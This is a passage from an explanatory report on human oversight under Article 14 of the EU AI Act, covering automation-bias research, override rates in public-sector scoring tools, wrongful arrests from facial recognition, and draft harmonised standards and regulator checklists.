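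Article 14(5) requires confirmation from both reviewers, not an average of their judgements, so one rejection is enough to stop a false match. The second reviewer's effect depends on how strongly the two reviewers' mistakes are correlated. In the weekly experiment, two people's ratings had a correlation of about 0.5, partly because both were usually right. If people are right 80 per cent of the time and make mistakes independently, their yes-or-no answers still have a correlation of 0.36. A rough conversion gives a correlation of about 0.25 between the mistakes in the experiment.

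With that figure, two reviewers who must both say "same" would wrongly confirm about 10 per cent of the face pairs showing different people, compared with 23 per cent for one reviewer. They would also reject 28 per cent of the correct matches, compared with 17 per cent. The rule would more than halve the wrong confirmations, provided that neither reviewer influences the other and that the faces are no harder than those in the experiment. Real alerts involve lookalikes, so the faces could easily be harder.

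### How the software's verdict changes what people see

Two reviewers who work separately can still share a source of error if both see the software's verdict. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) describes an early experiment in which a fictitious algorithm gave the correct answer on 60 per cent of face pairs, a wrong one on 20 per cent and no verdict on the rest. People were more accurate when the verdict was right and less accurate when it was wrong, even though the experimenters had told them to ignore it. In the 2025 study itself, time pressure made people rely on the algorithm more.

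*The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* reports Howard and colleagues' finding that invented answers from another person also biased face-matching decisions. On this evidence, if the stadium operator's colleague opens a file that she has marked "confirmed", her answer can change his own judgement of the faces even if he is trying hard.

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) tested a task closer to police work. In it, 149 participants compared a perpetrator's face with three candidates that a search had supposedly returned. In one task, each candidate came with a randomly assigned confidence score, and in the other with randomly assigned biographical details, some of which suggested guilt. Participants rated the candidate with the high score, or with the incriminating details, as looking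 most like the perpetrator. They also most often misidentified the candidate with the incriminating details as the perpetrator.

The candidate's name and record can distort a comparison, just as the score can. If the stadium's screen shows both reviewers that the candidate has a previous ban for fighting, their two confirmations may mostly reflect the ban.

Changing how the software presents its result helps only a little. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with a real and highly accurate algorithm, in which only one pair of faces in ten showed different people. Some participants saw the algorithm's similarity score and others saw only its decision. Both groups were equally accurate, but those who saw only the decision leaned more towards "match" and were overconfident about difficult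 pairs.

The algorithm made no mistakes on these faces and no participant matched it, so overruling it could only make the result worse. This is the best argument against adding reviewers, and it will become stronger as algorithms improve. But it holds only where the algorithm is nearly always right. Searching a large database for a blurred face from a stadium camera is much harder than comparing two photographs, and the person may not be in the database.

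Carragher and Hancock mention that statistically combining a person's independent judgement with the algorithm's improves accuracy, whereas people who see a highly accurate algorithm's answer before deciding often make poor use of it. This supports hiding the score until the reviewer has answered. The company can still use the score afterwards.

### What "separately verified" would have to mean

For the second person to add much, both reviewers would have to record a verdict before seeing the other's answer. The evidence is that participants in Cymek and Manzey's open experiment copied scripted colleagues, and that a partner's answer affected people's face matching. Cymek's 2024 results are a reason for some caution, since an open check did about as well as a blind one. Cymek also cites research on breast screening in which a blind second reading found marginally more cancers than an open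 one but produced slightly more false alarms.

Hiding the first reviewer's answer on the second reviewer's screen may not be enough to make the check blind. Since one rejection stops a match, a company can save time by passing on only the alerts that the first reviewer has confirmed. The second reviewer then knows the first answer because he has received the file. In the hypothetical season with 1,000 false alerts and 200 correct ones, the first reviewer would pass on 480 (300 false and 180 correct). For the check to be blind, the second reviewer would have to see all 1,200, or at least a mixture that includes some the first reviewer rejected.

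The order of the reviewers matters for the same reason. Cymek's participants knew whether they were first or second, so the experiment did not test whether hiding the order would help. This would be easy to try if every alert went to both reviewers at once, and neither could then assume that the other had already checked it.

Reviewers would also have to be individually responsible. In the monitoring experiments, people worked about as hard as solo participants when they expected feedback on their own performance, but much less hard when only the team's result counted. The Act requires a log of who verified each match, but being named in a log that nobody examines probably motivates reviewers less than expecting feedback does. To give feedback, the company would need to store each reviewer's verdicts and know some of the right answers. It could insert false matches to get those answers.

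Finally, the reviewers would have to judge the match separately from the software, as far as possible. They will inevitably know that it has raised an alert, but the vendor can hide the score, the ranking and the person's record until each reviewer has compared the faces. On the lenient reading of Article 14(5), however, two people who glance at the same "94% match" and click "confirm" would count as having verified it separately.

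The participants in these experiments were not police officers deciding whom to arrest. Most were students or paid volunteers, and the pairs were strangers of similar ability. Officers may take more care because a mistake could lead to the arrest of an innocent person, and their forces could select them for their skill with faces. But officers also know each other and differ in rank. Cymek cites interviews with health workers who double-check medicines, which suggest that they defer to authority, feel less individually responsible and skip checks when short of time. All of these problems could arise at once when a constable has to confirm her sergeant's identification. Loafing may also be greater at work than in a laboratory, where people assume that someone is watching.

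## Records from systems already in use

The experiments cannot show whether officials handling real cases behave like students in a laboratory. Several governments have used scoring software for years and let staff accept or change each result, and some figures on what the staff did are public. None of these systems was subject to Article 14, because Poland scrapped its tool in 2019, Spain's tools predate the high-risk rules, and the British and American authorities discussed here are outside the EU. Some of the tools may not count as AI systems under the Act. The Polish one, for example, added up points by a fixed formula. But the people using these tools had much the same job as an overseer under Article 14.

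### Poland's profiles of unemployed people

The EDPS's example of overseers without causal power comes from Polish job centres, which began sorting unemployed people into three "profiles" in 2014. Staff interviewed each person and filled in a questionnaire, and the software scored the answers and recommended a profile. Profile II offered the widest range of help, such as training and subsidised jobs, while profile III offered very little. People had no right to challenge the result, and staff who wanted to change it had to enter a justification.

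Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), report the labour ministry's figures for the first half-year. Staff overrode 0.6 per cent of the profiles that the software generated. Of the staff who did the profiling, 51.7 per cent never changed a profile, and in 32 per cent of the job centres nobody did. The override rate probably rose later, but it stayed below 4 per cent.

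The software was not good enough to explain why staff corrected so few profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues found that it relied on unreliable data and misapplied a psychometric model, and that its designers had fitted the formula to assumptions made in advance. The ministry had wanted about 20 per cent of people in profile I, 60 per cent in profile II and 20 per cent in profile III. It later changed the target to 15, 70 and 15, and expected this to change the profiles of more than a tenth of unemployed people. If those people's needs had not changed, at least one of each person's two profiles was wrong, so one version of the formula must have misplaced at least 5 per cent of all unemployed people, a larger share than staff ever corrected.

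Over-reliance on the computer explains only part of this. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) reports that staff were critical of the algorithm but still reluctant to overrule it, partly because of government policy and the way their offices worked. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) cites an official evaluation in which 44 per cent of job-centre staff called the tool useless for their daily work. Staff who already distrusted the tool would have learned little from a warning about automation bias.

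In 2019, Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues surveyed one randomly chosen member of staff at each of 190 job centres and asked what they did when a profile seemed wrong. Eighteen per cent said they always corrected it, 40 per cent usually did, 9 per cent did so about half the time, 24 per cent usually left it alone and 9 per cent never changed it. If "usually" means three times in four, staff corrected nearly 60 per cent of the profiles they doubted. Since the override rate was below 4 per cent, they would have doubted fewer than 7 per cent of all profiles, which is surprisingly few given how many of them thought the tool useless.

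Some staff may have exaggerated how often they made corrections, or they may have changed the result without overriding it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe hidden ways of working around the system, and GISWatch reports that staff sometimes adjusted a profile to meet the unemployed person's expectations. For example, an adviser who thinks a woman needs a training course can choose questionnaire answers that put her in profile II. The records then show an accepted profile and no human intervention.

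This kind of workaround may help the woman, but it is poor oversight. The adviser gives no reason, nobody can review the decision, and the false answers stay in the data the ministry uses to judge its formula. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same tool, groups the influences on staff into those related to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Article 14 mainly concerns the last group.

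Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the profiling law in 2018 because the law itself did not specify which personal data the job centres could use. The government withdrew the tool the following year. The ruling did not depend on whether staff had overseen the software well.

### Spain: domestic violence and prisons

When a woman reports domestic violence to the Spanish police, officers enter her answers to a set of questions into VioGén, which rates the risk of another attack from no appreciable risk to extreme risk. Police protection starts at "medium". Eticas (2024), a foundation that audits algorithms, reverse engineered the system from outside. Its summary, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, states that officers keep the automatic score in 95 per cent of cases.

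According to a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, officers can raise a score but not lower it, so the remaining 5 per cent are all increases. That makes the figure hard to compare with Poland's. If officers considered 50 of 1,000 scores too low and 100 too high, they would disagree with 15 per cent of the scores, but the system would record an override rate of 5 per cent.

A one-way override is easy to defend here, since underestimating the danger to a woman is much worse than protecting her unnecessarily. It also limits the harm an officer can do by not believing her. But under Article 14(4)(d), overseers must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output in any particular situation. The Spanish authorities would have to argue that blocking downward corrections is "appropriate and proportionate".

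According to another account in the AI Incident Database, the same audit found that officers raise the score less often when they feel overworked. This is worrying because a woman's need for protection does not depend on how busy the police station is. The auditors warn that their sample of victims and lawyers was not representative.

Outsiders can't easily check the 95 per cent figure or find out how many of the accepted scores were wrong. Eticas offered the interior ministry a free, confidential internal audit several times from 2018, without result. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that the government had not released comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness and had refused to open the algorithm to an outside audit. The government has since overhauled the programme, so the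 figure may no longer hold (Spain in English, *Spain overhauls ‘VioGén’ programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence*, 2025).

Catalonia's prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, but prison professionals make the final assessment. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that the professionals' assessment appears to match the algorithm's in the great majority of cases. That description is too vague to compare with the Polish rate.

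This agreement could arise without automation bias. The computer scientist Carlos Castillo Ocaranza reports that in his group's research the tool was about as accurate as human experts and tended to be more lenient. If the tool and the experts are about equally accurate and use the same facts, they should often agree.

The outcome data are limited. Eticas cites a Catalan study of prisoners given temporary release in 2010, only 410 of whom had a full RisCanvi evaluation. Of those rated at medium or high risk of a violent offence, 42.7 per cent did not reoffend. Their ratings were not necessarily wrong, because a medium risk is a probability and many people at medium risk will never reoffend. The sample also leaves out everyone whom the prisons considered too dangerous to release, so nobody can know whether those people's ratings were right.

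An override rate also leaves out decisions for which the software produced no valid score. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had...* (2025) covers violence in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022. Of the 7,302 prisoners involved, 5,785 had no valid assessment at the time, because the prison had not done one or the last one had expired after six months. Even a perfect review of the existing scores would not have covered these prisoners.

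### When rejecting takes more work

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend cases for immigration decisions and enforcement. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes internal documents that the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom of information requests. Officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but need not explain why they accept one. They also have more time to change a rejection than an acceptance, so an official who realises late that she wrongly accepted a recommendation may be unable to correct it in the system.

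The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator for data protection and freedom of information, reports that the Home Office described IPIC to it as a set of rules that only makes recommendations and is "not an automated decision-making tool". The Home Office said that a member of staff considers each recommendation and that there are no targets for how many to accept or reject.

The lack of such targets is only partly reassuring, because an official with a backlog can save time by accepting recommendations whether or not her manager counts rejections. In the annotation experiment by Beck and colleagues, people who had to do extra work to correct a figure missed more errors, and IPIC's design closely matches that condition. Privacy International's documents describe the design but do not contain an acceptance rate, so they show that officials have an incentive to rubber-stamp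 but not whether they do so.

In a qualitative legal study of Spain, Martínez Cristóbal attributes officials' readiness to set aside their own judgement to automation bias and to a defensive culture in the civil service. Officials have another incentive to follow a score because they can blame the software if it is wrong, but have to explain themselves if they wrongly overrule it. Martínez Cristóbal concludes that the Act's oversight requirement is ineffective in practice. That conclusion is too strong because the requirement does not apply yet, although the same incentives will still exist when it does.

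### What an override rate can prove

These low rates could mean that the software is usually right or that nobody is checking it. The rates alone are not enough to tell which, though Green would probably see them as support for the view that people cannot do the job the law gives them.

Suppose two retail chains each score 1,000 CVs. The first has accurate software and a recruiter who checks its scores carefully. The second has poor software, and its recruiter approves nearly everything.

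| | Accurate software, careful recruiter | Poor software, hurried recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong scores she overrides | 16 | 15 |
| Correct scores she overrides | 4 | 5 |
| Total overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong scores she accepts | 4 | 185 |

If *e* is the share of scores that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong scores that the recruiter overrides and *f* the share of correct scores that she overrides, the override rate is

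*ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*

The rate is a single number that depends on three unknowns. In the first chain, *e* is 2 per cent and *c* is 80 per cent. In the second, *e* is 20 per cent and *c* is 7.5 per cent.

Checking the overrides would not help an auditor much, even though their written reasons make them the obvious records to check. Sixteen of the first recruiter's 20 overrides were right, and so were 15 of the second's. Both recruiters would look like competent overseers who rarely step in and usually have good reason when they do.

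The difference is in the scores they accepted. If an expert took 100 random CVs with accepted scores from each chain and reassessed them without seeing the scores, she would expect to find about 19 mistakes in the second chain and probably none or one in the first. This would take a day or two and would distinguish the two cases almost every time. Seeded errors would also distinguish them. If 20 wrong scores were planted among the real ones, the first recruiter should catch about 16 and the second should catch one or two, provided that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the natural ones.

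The expert's verdict is less certain for predictions. Nobody can tell from a file whether a prisoner will reoffend, so the expert can check only whether the score rests on correct facts and whether a careful colleague would have reached a similar conclusion. Later outcomes help, but only for prisoners the authority released.

Comparing overseers can also help if each has handled enough cases. At Poland's override rate of 0.6 per cent, a job centre with 200 profiles would average about one override and have a 30 per cent chance of none. A job centre with 2,000 profiles would average 12, so having none would suggest that its staff had stopped trying or that its managers had told them not to. The finding that 32 per cent of offices changed nothing is hard to interpret without knowing how many profiles each handled.

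A high override rate doesn't prove good oversight either. The officers in *Ligue des droits humains* who rejected at least five out of six airline passenger matches evidently checked them, but the figure mostly reflects how often the screening was wrong.

### Live facial recognition in London

Police trials in London provide rare data on what happened after people reviewed a system's output, because officers could check the identity of those they stopped. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the Metropolitan Police's trials of live facial recognition and published an independent report in July 2019. Software compared camera images of passers-by with a watchlist. When it raised an alert, an operator compared the two faces and officers on the street decided whether to stop the person.

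The software produced 42 alerts that Fussey and Murray could assess. Reviewers rejected 16 as not credible and judged the other 26 credible enough to act on, but four of the people flagged in those 26 disappeared into the crowd. Officers stopped the remaining 22, and identity checks showed that the software had matched 14 of them incorrectly and eight correctly.

The override rate was therefore 38 per cent (16 of 42), far higher than in Poland or Spain. Yet almost two-thirds of the people whom officers stopped had been wrongly matched. If all 16 rejected alerts were false, the reviewers caught 16 of 30 known false alerts, or 53 per cent. That percentage would be lower if some of the rejected alerts were correct, which nobody could check because those people were not stopped. The numbers are small, but they fit the laboratory finding that people are not very good at matching unfamiliar faces.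 Fussey and Murray also thought that officers tended to treat an alert as a reason to intervene, when they should have been deciding whether to intervene.

The Metropolitan Police objected to how critics presented these results and preferred to count false alerts as a share of all faces scanned, which gave an error rate of about 0.1 per cent. Both calculations are correct. The police figure measures the risk of a false alert for someone walking past the camera, but the reviewer needs to know the share of alerts that are wrong, because she sees only the alerts.

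The technology has improved a great deal since then. In the year to September 2025, the force scanned more than three million faces and reported about 2,000 alerts, ten of them false. A reviewer who confirmed every alert would have been right more than 99 per cent of the time, so a very low override rate would now be reasonable. However, reviewers can easily miss false matches this rare. Eight of the ten false alerts concerned Black people, which an overall accuracy figure does not show.

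South Wales Police required two people, including at least one police officer, to decide to act on a facial recognition match before anyone approached a member of the public. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales held that this safeguard did not satisfy the force's duty to find out whether its software might discriminate by race or sex. The judges noted that people also make mistakes, particularly when identifying others. The ruling did not interpret the AI Act, but it suggests that a court might not accept a police force's use of two reviewers as an answer to every concern about its software.

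### Wrongful arrests in Detroit

Three arrests in Detroit show what happened as the police added reviewers. Usually, an analyst runs a still from a security camera through a database of photographs, and the software returns a list of candidates. The analyst picks one as a lead, and a detective looks for evidence before seeking an arrest warrant.

| Person and date of arrest | Rules when police ran the search | What went wrong |
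|---|---|---|
| Michael Oliver, July 2019 | Internal procedures only | A witness picked his photograph, although his arms had tattoos and the suspect's did not |
| Robert Williams, January 2020 | Internal procedures only | A security contractor who had not seen the theft picked his photograph after watching the video |
| Porcha Woodruff, February 2023 | A second examiner and a supervisor had to corroborate the lead | The victim picked an eight-year-old photograph of her, and she was eight months pregnant when officers arrested her |

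In September 2019, Detroit's civilian police board adopted formal rules that restricted facial recognition to violent crimes and home invasions. The rules required a second examiner and a supervisor to corroborate any match, and barred officers from arresting someone on a match alone. Some months earlier, police had used facial recognition to look for a man who stole watches from a shop, and the search had wrongly identified Williams. The new rules would have prohibited that search, but officers still arrested Williams on the old result four months after the board adopted the rules.

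Woodruff's case is the more serious one for Article 14(5), because the police rule required more than two people to check a match. The examiners and the supervisor could all correctly conclude that the two faces looked alike, because the software had selected hers for that reason. However carefully they worked, they were all comparing the same pair of images, and none of them had evidence of where Woodruff was at the time of the carjacking.

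Next, a witness picked a face from a set of photographs. This mostly confirmed the resemblance a fourth time, though it seemed to be an independent check. When software searches a large database for the person who looks most like the robber, the witness is likely to choose that person, even if he or she is innocent, because the other photographs usually show people who resemble the robber less. A witness's choice would be strong evidence if the police had found the suspect in another way, such as through a fingerprint.

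Detroit changed its rules twice after Woodruff's arrest. In August 2023, the police chief announced that detectives could no longer build a photo line-up on a facial recognition lead alone, and that two captains would have to review warrant requests in such cases. In June 2024, the city settled Williams's lawsuit for $300,000 and agreed that police may not arrest anyone based solely on facial recognition results, or on a line-up that directly follows a search without independent evidence. The city also agreed to audit its cases back to 2017.

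These changes add more reviewers and a different kind of evidence. A phone record, a number plate or an alibi can contradict a match even when the faces look identical. Article 14(5) does not require such evidence, and a country that uses the law-enforcement exemption can also drop the second reviewer.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, the Washington Post reported that police had wrongfully arrested at least eight Americans after facial recognition matches, and that 15 police departments had arrested suspects without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Officers had often skipped basic steps such as checking an alibi.

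In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams over an indecent exposure two months earlier. A facial recognition search had produced his photograph, and the victim picked him out. He was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and his phone's location data placed him miles away. Prosecutors dropped the case that summer. A reviewer could have noticed the height difference by comparing his file with the victim's description, but not by looking only at the faces.

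Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, spent more than five months in jail after police in Fargo, North Dakota, linked her to a bank fraud through facial recognition. A detective had compared the suspect with her driving licence and social media pictures and thought that they matched. He consulted only pictures of her, so his check relied on the same resemblance as the facial recognition match. Her bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, and she was released in December 2025.

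In January 2026, British police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, for a burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away. A software search of stored police photographs had suggested him. Thames Valley Police said its officers had made their own visual assessment before the arrest. That assessment would probably satisfy Article 26(10) of the AI Act, even though the officers began with the face the software had given them.

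### What the cases leave out

All of these cases became public because a check failed and the person could prove it. When a reviewer looks at a match, sees that the ears are different and closes the file, there is no arrest, no lawsuit and usually no news report. In 2020 Detroit's police chief, James Craig, estimated that the software would misidentify people about 96 per cent of the time if his officers relied on it alone. He said this at a meeting and was not reporting a measurement. If he was even roughly right, Detroit's examiners were rejecting many wrong candidates while letting a few through.

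Ten known wrongful arrests could therefore be consistent with very different levels of oversight. Reviewers would have let 10 per cent of false matches lead to an arrest if they had faced 100, but only 0.01 per cent if they had faced 100,000. No published count of the false matches that American reviewers have rejected shows which figure is closer to the true rate.

The known wrongful arrests are also an undercount. Williams could show that he had been elsewhere, Woodruff was visibly pregnant, and both found lawyers. Someone without an alibi may accept a plea bargain, and someone stopped for five minutes on a London street may never learn why. Police reports sometimes omit that an investigation began with facial recognition, and then neither the suspect nor the court can identify the cause of the mistake.

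A police force could provide the missing figures by logging more than the minimum Article 12 requires. It would record each reviewer's verdict on every match, including rejections, and later add what investigators found out about the person.

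## Draft standards and tests of compliance

Records from systems in use take years to build up, but a provider has to show that its system complies with Article 14 before anyone uses it.

### Who checks the provider

The Act calls this check a conformity assessment, and under Article 43 the procedure depends on the type of system. The vendor of the CV-ranking software does its own assessment, and no outsider has to examine the software before the sale. The vendor reviews its quality management system, meaning its internal procedures for developing, testing and monitoring products. It compares its technical documentation with the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and confirms that it developed the software as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. The same procedure applies to every use in Annex III except biometrics.

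For AI in a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, the manufacturer follows the procedure in the product's safety law. The body that inspects the robot also checks the AI requirements.

Under the special rules for biometric systems, the vendor of the stadium's facial recognition software may assess its own compliance only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or the "common specifications" that the Commission can write where standards are missing. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The notified body examines the vendor's quality management system and documentation and can demand more evidence. If the vendor's tests do not satisfy the notified body, it must run its own. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified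 body.

Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include an assessment of the human oversight measures needed under Article 14. It does not expressly require providers to report how well people oversee the system with those measures. The hiring vendor's file could therefore describe a warning, an override button and an explanation of each score without any evidence that they had helped a recruiter catch a mistake. Article 9's testing requirements give an inspector a reason to ask for such evidence, but under self-assessment, inspections normally happen after the sale, if at all.

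### What a harmonised standard changes

Article 14 requires a result but does not specify how to achieve it. At the European Commission's request, two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards that set out methods. Providers do not have to use them, but if a provider follows a standard that the Commission has cited in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission explains in its questions and answers on standards that this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities.

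Suppose an inspector suspects that recruiters are approving the vendor's scores without reading them. If no standard has been cited, the vendor has to explain why its warning and screen design amount to effective oversight. But if the vendor can show that it followed a cited standard, the inspector has to prove that the system still falls short of Article 14.

A cited standard makes compliance easier to prove, and for biometric systems it can also allow self-assessment. Once standards cover all the requirements, a facial recognition vendor that applies them in full will no longer need a notified body. The content of the human oversight standard then matters a great deal, because police forces or stadiums might start using the system before anyone outside the company has examined its two-person check.

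According to the European Commission's formal request to the standards bodies, the presumption of conformity extends to Articles 9 to 15, as far as a standard covers them. It does not extend to Article 26, so buying software that follows the standard gives the retail chain no presumption about its recruiter's training or deadline.

The only harmonised standard under the Act so far, EN 18286, concerns quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. It covers the provider's internal procedures and does not settle what Article 14 requires.

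The wording of CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft, *prEN 18286* (2025), could influence how companies think about oversight. It defines "effectiveness" as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. By this definition, a vendor that planned only to print a warning would be fully effective once it had printed one. The draft also says that verifying whether controls on risks to fundamental rights work "can", but need not, include testing under real-world conditions. The final text may differ.

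### The draft standard on human oversight

The draft standard that bears directly on Article 14 is prEN 18229-3. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a catalogue entry from DIN, Germany's standards institute, lists 7 August 2026 as the English draft's publication date and 7 October as the end of the public comment period. DIN sells the draft but publishes its table of contents online. The clause titles show which subjects the draft covers, but not how strict its requirements are.

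This family of standards originally covered human oversight in Part 1, together with logging and transparency. In March 2026 Part 3 was still titled "Transparency and human oversight", according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), an entry from ISS, Serbia's standards institute. By August human oversight had its own part. According to its stated scope, BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* is primarily for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The draft is therefore written mainly for vendors, as Article 14 is.

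The table of contents that DIN published divides oversight measures into three categories. The titles do not define them, but they probably mean something like this for the CV-ranking software:

- *Retrospective review*: someone rereads a sample of rejected CVs at the end of the week.
- *Alert-triggered intervention*: the software asks the recruiter to look at a CV that it could not read properly.
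- *Continuous monitoring*: a person follows the scores as the software produces them and can step in at any time.

One clause covers the "reaction timeframe", presumably the time a person has to step in before harm occurs. That might be a day for a batch of rejection letters and a minute when a steward is walking towards a misidentified fan. Another clause concerns systems for which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, so the drafters accept that such systems exist. A third covers "overload and conflict". If it obliges the vendor to consider how many CVs one recruiter can review, it would address workload, a cause of automation bias that Article 14(4)(b) leaves out.

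The clauses on measures that the deployer carries out include one on "limitations on residual risk", which may restrict how much risk a provider can leave to the deployer through the instructions for use. This would go beyond Article 14(3), which lets the provider choose between building a measure into the system and leaving it to the deployer.

The draft has two clauses on automation bias, one on awareness and one on testing. The title of the second is surprising because Laux and Ruschemeier did not expect anyone to prescribe such tests. But both clauses and the next one, on interpreting outputs, begin on page 21, so awareness and testing together take up less than a page. A test procedure with sample sizes and pass marks would hardly fit. The test may also be optional. In European standards "shall" introduces a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so if the clause on testing uses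 "should", a vendor could skip the test and still follow the standard. No clause title refers to the state of research, which Laux and Ruschemeier wanted the standard to include.

The rules for remote biometric identification are longer, at about two pages. One clause covers "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs". This suggests that the drafters read the word "ensure" in Article 14(5) as requiring the software to block unreviewed identifications, not just requiring an instruction to the company using the system. Another clause covers "manual reviewer independence mechanisms". If it stops the second reviewer from seeing the first one's answer, the standard will adopt the strict reading of "separately". Other clauses cover the review process and its interface, documentation and the reviewers' competence.

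### How far the draft still has to go

artificialintelligenceact.eu lists six steps from the Commission's request to a standard with legal effect. The oversight draft has reached the third, the enquiry. A formal vote, publication and the Commission's assessment and citation come after it, and there was no sign in early December 2026 that the vote had taken place.

The quality management standard took about a year to go from enquiry to citation. At the same speed, the oversight standard would be cited around August 2027, less than four months before the rules start to apply to hiring software. A vendor that waits for it would have little time to redesign a screen and no time for a proper trial with recruiters.

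To prevent late rejections, the Commission undertook to check, before the public enquiry began, whether each requested standard was eligible for citation, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The Commission also blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. Another complaint concerns openness. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), a notice of 27 November, is relevant to Laux and Ruschemeier's worry that industry may capture the drafting, because outsiders would find capture hard to detect if they cannot see who proposed what.

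DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42105* (2025), a draft international standard, offers guidance on human oversight that companies can consult before a harmonised standard is available. Following it would create no presumption of conformity unless the European standards bodies adopted it as a harmonised standard and the Commission cited it.

### The Spanish guide and the EDPS checklist

Regulators have filled part of the gap with their own documents. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), wrote a non-binding guide to Article 14 with companies in its regulatory sandbox, a programme in which firms try out compliance under supervision. The guide is meant for use until the standards are available. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, turns the data protection supervisor's earlier analysis of mistaken assumptions into a self-assessment list for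 EU institutions. The EDPS states that the checklist is not a formal compliance tool.

| Subject | Draft standard (clause titles only) | AESIA | EDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Providers | Providers and deployers | EU institutions using automated systems |
| Automation bias | Awareness and testing | Training, with an assessment of what people learned | Training that uses known failures |
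| Planted errors | Not visible from the titles | Only in a test environment | Regularly, if this harms neither people nor operators' performance |
| Workload | Overload | No specific measure | Maximum per shift, and no other tasks during oversight |
| Second reviewer | Independence in biometric identification | A procedure for separate verification in biometric identification | Independent review of all high-stakes decisions |

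AESIA's main measure against automation bias is a "forced error mode". The provider builds in a function that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training to see whether people notice them. In one example, the software proposes an unsuitable insulin dose, and the doctor has to mark it as wrong and enter the right one. This does much more than a notice in a manual, because it lets people experience the system failing, which helped Bahner's participants. But AESIA does not suggest how many errors to plant or how many a person must catch.

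AESIA also recommends that the system record both the action it proposed and the action the person took, which is enough to calculate the override rate. For high-risk uses, the agency generally prefers that a person approve each output, and does not particularly recommend oversight after the event, since the harm may be hard to reverse. The draft standard includes retrospective review among its categories, so a vendor that relied only on weekly sampling might meet the standard but fall short of AESIA's recommendations.

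AESIA's guide describes biometric identification as a search through an entire population, and calls a search within a limited, preselected group "recognition". But the Commission counts comparing faces from stadium cameras with a database of offenders as remote biometric identification. A stadium operator that followed AESIA's distinction might wrongly conclude that its watchlist fell outside the two-person rule.

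The EDPS checklist covers workplace practices in more detail. It includes error detection rates and override frequency as performance indicators for management, regular tests of how people decide without the system, and a sample of decision logs (10 per cent, for example) that covers both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. It also includes a documented way for two reviewers to resolve disagreements and a record of how often they agree. Under the checklist, operators can stop the whole system without fear of reprisal, and the organisation responds to a failure by analysing its causes, avoiding the scapegoating that concerns Elish. Most of these measures depend on the employer, and a private retail chain has no duty to adopt any of them.

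### Checklists and empirical tests

All three documents could end up as checklists. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range from checklists to empirical testing.

A checklist turns Article 14 into items that an auditor can verify, such as whether the overseer has been warned about her tendency to trust the system too much, whether she has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. An auditor could complete such a list in an afternoon, and the vendor would know beforehand what to prepare. But oversight can fail even when every answer is yes. For example, the hurried recruiter who let 185 of 200 wrong scores through could have had the warning, the training and a stop button.

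Longer lists would not necessarily help. Langer and colleagues note that the possible items are endless, from the overseer's skills to the maximum length of her shift. Nobody has settled how often to repeat the check.

In an empirical test, people oversee the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice wrong outputs, step in when they should and override accurately. Researchers can also compare designs, such as two kinds of explanation. Such a test measures what Article 14(1) requires, but it needs staff who can run and interpret user studies, and probably more than one study. The results may not hold in another workplace, and a software update or a change of staff may make them out of date.

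Small vendors have the most to lose both from a requirement to run full trials, which they may be unable to afford, and from vague rules, which leave them unsure whether they comply. Langer and colleagues also warn that, without concrete standards, almost any oversight arrangement could pass as compliant, because a company can always argue in hindsight that it chose the best option available.

They suggest combining the approaches, for instance by adding an empirical test when the checklist gives no clear result. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. It would be safer to base the decision to test on how much influence the system has and how badly a mistake can hurt someone. A vendor whose scores largely determine who gets an interview would then run a test even if it satisfied every item on the checklist.

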